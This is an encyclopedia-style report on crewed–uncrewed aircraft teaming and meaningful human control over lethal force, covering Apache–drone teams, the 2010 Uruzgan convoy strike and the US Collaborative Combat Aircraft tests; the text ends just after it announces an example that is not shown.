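# Crewed–uncrewed teaming with AI support and human authority over lethal force

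## What the human and the machine each do, and what counts as control

Crewed–uncrewed teaming means operating crewed and uncrewed vehicles as one unit. Older texts call it manned–unmanned teaming, or MUM-T. Armies have paired helicopters with drones, and air forces are now pairing fighters with uncrewed jets. These jets fly beside the fighter or well ahead of it and carry sensors, jammers or missiles. Software flies the uncrewed machine, looks for threats and passes its findings to the crew. A person keeps lethal authority, the power to decide whether to use a weapon against a particular target.

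An uncrewed jet adds a radar and missiles to a formation without adding a pilot. Commanders can send it ahead of crewed aircraft into the range of enemy air defences, because no crew would die if it were shot down. It also needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, so designers expect it to be cheaper to build than a fighter, which would let an air force buy more. As Secretary of the US Air Force, Frank Kendall compared the planned American drones to remotely controlled versions of the sensor pods and weapons that fighters already carry.

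A pilot flying one aircraft cannot steer a second by hand, so the team depends on two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the uncrewed aircraft on its path and clear of other aircraft. Mission autonomy turns a broad order from the pilot, such as to search a valley for radars, into tactics by choosing which route to fly, which sensor to switch on and where to wait.

### One engagement, step by step

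US forces divide an attack on a target that emerges during a mission into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint doctrine on targeting, calls these steps "dynamic targeting". *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial handbook from The Lightning Press, gives the soldiers' name for them, the "kill chain". The wording goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

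The share of each step that software performs varies between systems. The table shows a plausible division of work when a pilot leading one armed uncrewed jet comes across a mobile missile launcher. The example is illustrative and isn't taken from doctrine.

| Step | The task | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target | Searches the area and picks a vehicle out of the radar and camera data | Chooses the area |
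| Fix | Establish what and where it is | Computes the position and classifies the vehicle as a launcher, with a confidence score | Checks the classification against other knowledge, time permitting |
| Track | Keep it in view | Holds the sensors on the vehicle and repositions the jet | Usually nothing |
| Target | Decide whether to attack, and how | Proposes a weapon and a firing position | Judges whether the attack is lawful and worth making, and gives or withholds weapons release authorisation, the permission for a specific launch |
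| Engage | Carry out the attack | Flies to the firing position and launches; the missile's computer steers it to the target | Can cancel up to the launch, seldom after it |
| Assess | Establish the result | Sends images and estimates the damage | Decides whether to attack again |

The person acts mostly in the fourth step, after software has picked one vehicle out of many and labelled it. Pilots also rely heavily on machines outside teaming. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range already gets all the information for that decision from sensors and processors, may have only seconds to decide, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. Teaming moves the sensor and the missile to a different aircraft, and software classifies the target before the pilot judges it.

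More than one person may be involved in the decision to use lethal force. In a strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have approved the target long before take-off, and the pilot carries out their decision. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may hold the main responsibility. The pilot sometimes decides alone, but only against a threat that appears mid-mission. Horowitz and Scharre note that this is also when time is shortest.

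### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for that person's approval. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition of this category as robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts unless somebody stops it. Many guns and missile batteries that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles work this way, because an attack may leave too little time to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with such defences. The crews operating these systems set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it, and turn it off when it no longer suits the situation. *Out of the loop* means that nobody takes part once the machine is running.

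These labels mislead unless the speaker specifies what the loop includes. An uncrewed jet can stabilize itself without human involvement, search an area under a pilot's supervision, and wait for the pilot's approval before firing, so all three labels can fit it at once. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) argues that a system counts as "in the loop" if the loop is drawn to include the pilot's decision to release the weapon, and that many who use the phrase never say where they have drawn it. It also objects that the metaphor treats the machine's process as given and the human as something to be fitted into it. Both criticisms are fair. The labels are still useful for one step, the launch of a weapon, but convey little about the other five.

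Decision support software detects, classifies, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to a person, whereas in autonomous engagement the software's output leads directly to a launch. In a 2011 doctrine note quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the UK Ministry of Defence imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports each contact to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation.

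The ministry thought such an attack could be lawful if the controlling system correctly applied the laws of war. It also admitted that a machine would find it very hard to follow two of their rules: distinction, which requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Whether or not that legal opinion is right, a teamed aircraft can use the same sensors, classifier and missile with or without a human decision to attack. The human decision is there because a force has chosen to require it, and the force could drop the requirement without building a new aircraft.

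### The case for human control, in premises

The reassurance that governments and manufacturers give about these teams comes down to a short argument:

1. The machine only informs and manoeuvres.
2. A person approves every use of force.
3. Therefore people control the force.

In statements collected by Article 36, British ministers told Parliament in 2012 and 2013 that all use of weapons by the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, depended on commands from its flight crew, and that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control".

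Even if a machine only provides information and a human must act before a weapon fires, the human may not be in control. Horowitz and Scharre, who take the example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, describe a person in a room who has to press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The bulb only provides information, and no weapon fires unless the person presses the button. Yet the person controls nothing that matters, because they do not know what the weapon will hit or why, and whoever or whatever switches on the bulb makes the decision.

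So the argument also needs the premise that each approval is an informed judgement, that the person could have withheld it, and that it determines what the weapon then does. Article 36 (2015) put the same demand more briefly to British members of parliament, saying that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

A person who relies on machine information can still have control. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range acts on a signal from a machine, but Horowitz and Scharre hold that this pilot controls the weapon, because the pilot combines the signal with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. On their account, control depends on what the person is able to do with the signal, so it is a matter of degree. A pilot with a labelled icon, an "approve" button and four seconds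 to decide has less control than the fighter pilot and more than the person in the room, but the presence of the button does not show how much.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because informing the pilot and manoeuvring the jet do much to decide the outcome. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, studied teams of human operators and drone swarms, mainly in disaster relief, and stresses that operators see a picture that software has already filtered, merged, scored and ranked. In the launcher example, the pilot is never shown a vehicle that the classifier misses, and may be shown a bus labelled as a launcher. The jet's position also affects what its cameras can capture and how long the pilot has before the chance to fire passes.

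A weak approval can itself cause harm. Longo cites Ben Green's argument that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to the people on the front line. Longo also cites Madeleine Elish, who calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

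### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 paper on UK policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with harm from weapons. The organisation objected that ministers' promise of human control excluded too little. Somebody sets parameters for every mission, even one in which the weapon then finds its own targets, so a government could field a fully autonomous weapon and claim to have kept that promise.

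Article 36 therefore listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information on the area around the target, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a person or system suggested this object as a target. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result. The requirement for a reason matters for decision support, because a label with a confidence score doesn't show the pilot why the system chose that label.

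The organisation applied all this to *individual attacks*. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon is carrying out several attacks that each need their own consideration. Later users of the term often left out "individual attacks". *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the resulting interpretations: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. A pilot could control a drone in the sense of being able to switch it off, yet lack control over its individual attacks.

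In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group allied with Article 36 in the campaign against autonomous weapons, called for the commander to have "full" awareness of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that war has hardly ever met this standard. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult came into use, and a stone cannot be recalled once thrown. They argued that governments will not accept a definition that outlaws weapons armies use without controversy, and that such a definition also fails to isolate what is new about autonomy.

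They proposed three components instead:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Their objection succeeds against the word "full", but it is less convincing against the demand for a way to abort, because it concerns a projectile in flight. An uncrewed jet may need minutes to reach its firing position, and a pilot with a working radio link can call off the attack during that time. They also assume that people control the weapons now in use and base their definition of control on those cases, so applying it is unlikely to reveal faults in present practice.

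In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. In the original theory, that process takes place in a human mind. The two Delft philosophers extended it to the person and the machine together, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

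The first is *tracking*. In plain words, the system's behaviour has to change when the relevant facts change and when the relevant human reasons change. For the part about facts they adapted Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that the fact in question is whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
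- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both statements are about what *would* happen, so a correct report on one occasion proves neither. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A classifier that had learned to recognise missile launchers by the forest clearings around them would have the same defect, and a good test score on similar pictures would hide it. Likewise, the part about reasons requires the system to stop pursuing the attack if the commander's grounds for it no longer hold.

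The second condition is *tracing*. For anything the system does, at least one of the people who design or use it must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any misuse. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will make the morally weighty decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overrate the machine because they lack training. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one has both kinds of understanding, so no one is in a position to answer for the result.

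On this account, a person's approval of each shot is not enough for control, and it is not always required. Asaro and others insist that a person decide close to the time of each attack, while the legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued that proper NATO targeting procedure before the launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point that a person can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to do this. They add that control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control and is therefore guilty.

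### Five conditions of control

Five conditions can replace the missing premise. The list is this report's own synthesis of the literature above, meant for comparing cases. It is not an agreed legal test, and the writers cited differ on how much of each condition is enough.

1. *Information.* The person knows enough about the target, its surroundings, the weapon and the grounds for the recommendation to judge the attack. Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre both require this, and both settle for adequate rather than complete knowledge. It fails when the screen shows a launcher with a high confidence score and leaves out the ambulance parked beside it.

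2. *Time and attention.* The person can think about this particular attack before deciding. The robot arms control committee asked for time to deliberate; Horowitz and Scharre ask only that the decision be conscious. It fails when a request arrives while the pilot is evading a missile and the pilot approves it to clear the screen.

3. *Power to refuse.* "No" is a real option, both in the controls and in the chain of command. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, who write about AI in general, likewise want people to keep the ability to reject or alter a system's output wherever lives are at stake. It fails when a squadron treats every refusal as a mistake to explain, and its pilots stop refusing.

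4. *Faithful execution.* The machine does what the person approved and nothing else. This takes in the tracking condition and the demand for design and testing in Horowitz and Scharre. It fails when a pilot approves an attack on a launcher and the missile homes in on a bus that is driving past it.

5. *A responsible person.* Somebody identifiable understands the system and answers for its use, as the tracing condition requires. It fails when engineers know that the classifier confuses buses with launchers and rely on pilots to catch the errors, while the pilots believe that the engineers have cured the fault.

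The first two conditions are listed separately because they can fail independently and need different remedies. For example, a better display does not help a pilot who has no time to look at it. Horowitz and Scharre combine the two in their first component, an "informed, conscious" decision.

Other writers define control differently. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends a test of time, geography and discernment. The five conditions do not list geography separately, because limiting where a weapon may operate mainly keeps its behaviour predictable, which is part of faithful execution. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose scheme Longo adopts, require the overseer to have causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The five conditions do not cover intentions, so a commander with bad ones could meet them. Governments have agreed on much less. Amoroso and Tamburrini,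 in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that international consensus extends only to the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. US policy sets its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

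## Helicopters and drones in Afghanistan

The first crewed–uncrewed teams used widely in war paired the US Army's Apache attack helicopters with two drones, the Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle. Software did much less in these teams than in the launcher example. People controlled the drones, watched the video and decided what it showed.

The aircraft make up for each other's weaknesses, as figures in the U.S. Army's main aviation manual, *Army Aviation* (2020), show. An Apache can carry 16 Hellfire missiles but runs out of fuel after about two hours. A Gray Eagle can stay up for 22 hours unarmed, or for less time with as many as four Hellfires. The later model of the Shadow, used mainly for reconnaissance, stays up for eight hours or more. A drone can therefore watch a road all night, and the helicopter crew needs to arrive only when there is something to attack, having seen very little of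 what led to the attack.

In 2003 the Army moved its drones from the Military Intelligence branch to the Aviation branch, and their work shifted from strategic intelligence to scouting for combat units. *Identifying Critical Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills for Unmanned Aircraft System Operators* (Sticha, Howse and colleagues, 2012) traces some of the tactics to Task Force ODIN, a programme begun in 2006 to counter roadside bombs. Its drone operators found the enemy, and its armed helicopters attacked from a safer distance, "sometimes without even having to see the target itself". This protects the helicopter crew, but a pilot may fire based on someone else's description of the target.

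In 2012 Sticha and colleagues described teaming doctrine as still in its infancy. Earlier research had found that new Shadow operators often left their initial course without the skills for scouting missions. In a survey, helicopter pilots and drone operators had disagreed substantially about each aircraft's capabilities and role.

### The five levels of interoperability

How much a helicopter crew can see and do depends on its link to the drone. US forces grade this link on five levels of interoperability. The definitions below come from the *Operational Requirements Document for the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Tactical Control System*, a US specification for drone control equipment. The Williams Foundation (2017), an Australian think tank on air power, reports that a NATO standard, STANAG 4586, also has five such levels.

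1. *Level 1 is second-hand video or data.* The drone's pictures reach the crew through somebody else, such as a command post. The crew learns about ground that it can't see for itself, but other people have chosen what to pass on. It has no power over the drone and can only ask for a different view.

2. *Level 2 is video or data straight from the drone.* The crew can now see what the drone's own operators see and compare it with their description. If the operators report a man with a rifle and the crew sees a man with a spade, the crew can object. It still has to ask the operators to move the camera.

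3. *Level 3 adds control of the payload,* meaning the camera and whatever other equipment the drone carries. The crew can zoom in on a figure or look back along the road without asking anybody. It may also gain a part in the attack, because some drones carry a laser that marks a target for a missile. In a test that the U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes, an Apache pilot took level 3 control of a Shadow's payload to scout a target and point the laser at it.

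4. *Level 4 adds control of the flight,* except for launch and recovery. The crew can send the drone round to the far side of a building, or keep it over a vehicle until the passengers get out. This gives the crew its greatest power to find things out, at the price of a second aircraft to look after.

5. *Level 5 is full control from take-off to landing.* The crew no longer depends on a ground team to launch the drone or bring it home. That adds responsibility for the aircraft, but hardly anything to what the crew knows about a target.

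The five definitions describe how much control a crew has over the drone. They don't cover the decision to fire, because authority to use lethal force comes from orders and rules of engagement. Under the U.S. Army manual, the ground commander controls how aviation distributes its fire when the enemy is in close contact with friendly troops; otherwise the aviation commander does. A crew at level 4 may therefore need clearance to fire from an officer who has no video.

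By 2014 Apaches in Afghanistan had two versions of the drone link. *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes a level 2 link on the older AH-64D and a level 3 and 4 link on the AH-64E, with a range of more than 50 kilometres. Some crews used the drone's sensor as the line of sight for their own weapons. In a 2013 test at Fort Irwin, California, a Gray Eagle sent video to an Apache more than 100 kilometres away, whose crew used it to direct artillery onto a target without leaving their assembly area. Van Riper was the Army's product manager for Apache sensors. His article is good evidence that the link worked, but it contains no data on mistaken attacks and doesn't show that crews with the link identified people more accurately.

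### The definition now, and the end of the Shadow

The U.S. Army's 2020 manual defines manned–unmanned teaming as the integrated manoeuvre of Army helicopters and drones to conduct movement to contact (advancing to find the enemy), attack, reconnaissance and security tasks. A helicopter that only receives a drone's video might not qualify, because the two aircraft must also manoeuvre together. The definition excludes an Air Force drone that finds a target for an Army helicopter, because it covers only Army aircraft. The manual lists better target identification among the benefits of teaming.

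The Army has since retired the Shadow, one of the drones in that manual. The training battalion at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, held a retirement ceremony for it on 19 March 2024 (Jennings, 2024, *Shadow UAS retires after decades of service*). Army headquarters had ordered an end to Shadow flights by 1 April, according to the U.S. Army's *2-13th Aviation Regiment takes off into the future*. The replacement must take off vertically, because in a large war the Army can't count on having runways like those it had years to build in Afghanistan.

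Many of the helicopters that flew with the Shadow are also being withdrawn. The 2020 manual placed Shadows in air cavalry squadrons, the Army's helicopter scouting units. Molinelli (2025) reports in *The evolution of US Army Aviation* a plan to deactivate 11 of these squadrons, most of them equipped with the AH-64D, to make room for uncrewed systems. The Army still uses the Gray Eagle with the Apache and tested the connections between them again in January 2026.

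The technical standards have changed more than the definition has. The U.S. Army (2026) now keeps one set for the drones it flew from about 2006 to 2024 and a newer set for current and future ones. The newer set covers "collaborative and autonomous behaviors" and lets one platform work with several others at once. It prepares for software to do more of a drone's work, whereas under the five levels a person took over more and more of it.

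### The convoy in Uruzgan

The attack that best tests this kind of team took place in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. It involved an Air Force Predator drone and two Army helicopters, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident* identifies as Kiowas, a type of light armed scout, rather than Apaches. This combination falls outside the Army's definition, but the drone watched and the helicopters fired, as in an Apache team.

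Much of the work drones did in Afghanistan was finding and watching targets for other aircraft. In 2010 coalition aircraft released 5,102 weapons over the country, and only 278 of them came from drones, according to US Central Command figures in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on the website Geographical Imaginations.

That morning US Special Forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod. Three vehicles were on a road about seven miles from them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The vehicles held more than 30 civilians, but the ground force commander believed they held insurgents on their way to outflank him and reinforce the fighters near the village. Gregory, who worked from the investigation file, lists students returning to university, shopkeepers, people with medical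 appointments, men hoping to find work in Iran, and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a people with a long history of persecution, and they had chosen to travel together for safety because they feared the Taliban. From the air, vehicles travelling together in this way can look much like a Taliban group.

The information passed through several hands on its way to the helicopters:

- *The Predator crew.* A pilot and a sensor operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed the vehicles for hours with a camera that could film in colour or infrared.
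- *The screeners.* Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same pictures and gave the crew their assessments of what was in them.
- *The controller.* The Predator's pilot reported by radio to a forward air controller, the person who directs aircraft for troops on the ground. The controller was with the Special Forces.
- *The command posts.* Headquarters in Afghanistan were supposed to analyse the situation and advise the ground commander.
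- *The ground force commander.* He decided that the convoy was hostile and cleared the helicopters to attack.
- *The helicopter crews.* They fired missiles and rockets into the convoy.

Two children had been visible among the vehicles before the attack, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The problem was how the Predator crew handled such signs of civilians. An Army investigator reviewed the transcript of the crew's conversations and marked 19 passages that in his view showed a predisposition to confirm the convoy as a target. He found that in 13 passages the crew had altered the screeners' assessments to fit that predisposition. He said the crew pushed back whenever somebody suggested that the vehicles might not be a target, and kept doing so until after the strike.

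Gregory reports that the crew's squadron commander defended them. He said the crew had argued only among themselves, over the intercom, out of frustration with screeners who would not commit to a firm judgement, and that the pilot never let this affect what he told the controller by radio. He added that the controller had been leaning towards an attack before the crew formed any view, and had led the crew to expect one. The investigation found instead that the crew's wish to use force had skewed their reports and distorted the picture on which the ground commander acted. A pilot can do this without telling a controller anything false, by reporting a suspected weapon at once and leaving a possible child for later.

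At 05:31 the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he could stay at most five more minutes unless somebody gave him a target, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The ground commander still waited several hours before approving an attack. When it came, some officers watching the live video at first thought the vehicles had hit a Taliban bomb.

The first official statement, ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), came out the next day and still described the people in the convoy as "suspected insurgents". It also reported that the ground force had found women and children when it reached the scene.

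### What the investigation found

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation within hours of learning about the civilian casualties. Major General Timothy McHale led it with advice from five senior officers, and witnesses gave sworn statements. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The exact death toll remains uncertain, but the Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of people killed.

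McHale blamed the Predator crew, the command posts and the ground commander. The crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts functioned poorly and failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were going or what they were likely to do, even though a drone had been filming the convoy for hours.

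McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", but as an Army investigator he could not recommend discipline for Air Force personnel, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to look into the crew's conduct. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) stressed failures of communication and decision-making in both ground and air units, including the special operations forces.

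Later critics have put most of the blame on the Predator crew. Gregory thinks this is partly because nearly everybody who has written about the strike since 2011 has relied on a redacted transcript of the crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained and published that year. After reading the wider file, he concludes that people on the ground and in other aircraft had already decided to treat the convoy as a threat, and that the crew then adopted and strengthened that view. His account fits McHale's findings better than one in which two people in Nevada misled everybody else, since the command posts had their own duty to check.

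### Which conditions held

People held lethal authority at every step in Uruzgan, and no AI took part. Information was the only one of the five conditions of control that clearly failed, because the commander approved the attack on a false belief about who was in the convoy. He had hours to think, and his long wait suggests that he could withhold approval. The helicopters attacked the vehicles he had cleared them to attack.

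The condition of a responsible person was only partly met. The ground commander had approved the attack, and six officers received reprimands or admonishments. But the ground commander, who answered for the decision, had not handled the evidence, and responsibility for the false picture was spread across two services and several headquarters. The crew's own commander attributed it to the controller.

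Stricter rules on approval would probably not have prevented the Uruzgan strike, because strict rules were already in place. In July 2009 McChrystal had told commanders at all levels to scrutinize and limit air attacks likely to harm civilians. Two months later, near Kunduz, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, and a German commander ordered American F-15s to bomb them. The pilots saw crowds around the tankers and proposed to scatter the people with a show of force, but the commander overruled them, and they had no power to refuse. The bombs killed at least 60 civilians by the lowest estimate. McChrystal told his officers afterwards that they needed to know what they were hitting. The commander in Uruzgan had the power to refuse a strike but, unlike the pilots at Kunduz, lacked good information.

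As late as 2014, Van Riper counted Apaches as the only Army helicopters with fully integrated teaming equipment, so the Kiowa crews in 2010 had nothing equivalent. A level 2 link to the cockpit might have helped them by letting them compare the Predator's pictures with what they had heard about the convoy. But they would have had far less time to do this than the screeners did, and they would have started out believing the vehicles were hostile. Many officers who directed ground operations, including the commander at Khod, already considered armed helicopters more discriminating than jets because they flew lower and slower.

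### Whether automated detection would have helped

Supporters of AI can answer that Uruzgan is a reason to use it. Software that detects people in video doesn't get tired, frustrated or eager for a strike. It could examine every frame and keep a running count of the passengers. If its results went straight to the ground commander, a drone crew could not tone them down.

The answer is partly right, because software might have found women or children whom the analysts missed. But the signs that the analysts did notice made no difference, because the people receiving their reports had already decided what the convoy was. A crew that discounted a human analyst could also have discounted an alert reading "possible child, 60 per cent". Bypassing the crew does not require AI either, since the screeners could have reported directly to the ground commander.

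Software can also identify a threat where there is none. It would have worked from the same pictures as the screeners, and it might have labelled a tool as a rifle. Everybody in the chain was prepared to believe there was a rifle, and people may defer to a machine's label even when they have reason to doubt it.

The video had raised similar hopes. The Predator's pictures were supposed to be clearer than those from conventional strike aircraft, and Gregory recalls that a senior US military lawyer had expected such technology to make the rules that protect civilians more effective. In Uruzgan, the drone provided hours of video, but the commander still did not know who was in the vehicles.

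Any remedy would have to restore what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, which failed in Uruzgan when the team treated a harmless convoy as it would have treated a hostile one. A detector would restore tracking only if its report of a child changed what the commander did. Engineers could run a detector on recorded drone video and count how many children it finds, but they would also have to test the crew to learn whether a crew that expects an attack would believe the detector.

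## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft: how a pilot directs a drone and authorises a shot

Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that carry air-to-air missiles and fly with its fighters. A fighter pilot gives these jets broad orders and onboard software determines how to carry them out, whereas a remote crew steered the Predator over Uruzgan.

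The first phase, Increment 1, has two designs. General Atomics, the maker of the Predator, builds the FQ-42 Vengeance, and the defence technology company Anduril builds the FQ-44 Fury. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, began flight tests in August and October 2025. The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

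Funding is less settled than the contracts suggest. The Air Force asked for $2.37 billion for fiscal year 2027, more than half of it for research and development. General Atomics states in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) that it is building the aircraft with its own investment while the government's funding plans mature. Stassis reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) that in September 2026 one FQ-42A reached Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which the Predator crew watched the convoy.

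At a Pentagon briefing in 2022, Air Force generals explained why they wanted such an aircraft. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* quotes Major General Scott Jobe, then head of plans at Air Combat Command, as saying that a pilot in an air battle eventually has to make a decision about survival, which was a bad position to put an American in. Jobe also expected a lot of capability at a lower price than before. The Air Force wants more aircraft for a possible war with China, and drones would extend the reach of a fighter's sensors.

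Jobe left lethal force to a person because he saw no path "right now" to a fully autonomous drone that would be effective in combat and also respect American values and the law of armed conflict. Since that reason depends on the present state of the technology, the commitment may lapse when the technology improves. It would survive if it rested on accountability instead, because even a perfect classifier cannot be held responsible for a death.

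### What the 2026 flights tested

Fighters flew in formation with both prototypes in summer 2026, but their pilots did not control the drones. In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot issued what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force will pair its first CCAs only with the F-22 and is considering other fighters, including the F-35A and F-16, for later.

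The flight showed that a pilot in a single-seat fighter can give orders to a drone in the air and that the drone will act on them. It is hard to conclude much more, because the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres and combat tasks the drone performed or which software it used (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The pilot also directed only one drone, so the flight is weak evidence of what the workload would be with several.

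The YFQ-44A had fired the programme's first missile in July, over the Mojave Desert in California. It was an AIM-120, the radar-guided weapon that US fighters use against aircraft beyond visual range. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis's paper, Military Times, that the missile was inert. In November, the YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range, also in California. The YFQ-44A has no such bay and fired from a rail under its wing, as D'Urso (2026) points out in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Rogoway (2026) argues in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the FQ-42 could go closer to enemy defences while armed, because carrying missiles inside helps a stealthy aircraft stay hard to see on radar.

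Both firings were at a digital target, with no real aircraft. They tested whether the drone could carry an order through to a launch, but could not test whether its sensors would find an enemy aircraft or tell one from an airliner. This is a sensible order in which to test a new weapon, but it means that the programme's most public successes concern the end of the engagement, after a person has decided to fire.

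Both types should soon face a harder test. They are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to see how the drones work with crewed aircraft. The most useful result on the question of control would be a record of how often pilots refused or overrode the software's proposals, and why.

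### How an order reaches the drone

In the CCA programme, different companies can supply the flight autonomy and the mission autonomy. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that flight autonomy is closely tied to the safety-critical software of a particular aircraft. Mission autonomy sits above it and can move between airframes, much as a human pilot can. Collins Aerospace's mission program, Sidekick, flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026 while a person on the ground managed the system. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, flew the YFQ-44A later that month.

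The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard the US government owns, defines the connection between the two layers. Any mission program that complies must be able to work with the flight software of any aircraft that complies. A Shield AI manager told the magazine that fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. On one YFQ-44A flight, Helfrich's team ran Hivemind, then switched to a second mission program without landing. Anduril reported that the second program was its own software, Lattice, and that it flew the same test points.

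This separation lets the Air Force choose the best aircraft and the best software independently, and a software company can update its program without anyone having to reassess whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The separation does not help with judging targets. Flight software can keep a new version of Hivemind from endangering the aircraft, but it does not check whether that version still recognises an airliner.

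In an earlier test, in October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stood in for a CCA. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* presents the flight as groundwork for pairing the F-22 with the new drones. General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and the radio maker L3Harris paid for the test themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*, and have described the hardware that connects the fighter to the drone.

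In the following invented example, a pilot with this equipment wants a drone to patrol a block of airspace 50 kilometres ahead. The equipment in the first three steps comes from the 2025 test, and the last two steps follow the reference architecture.

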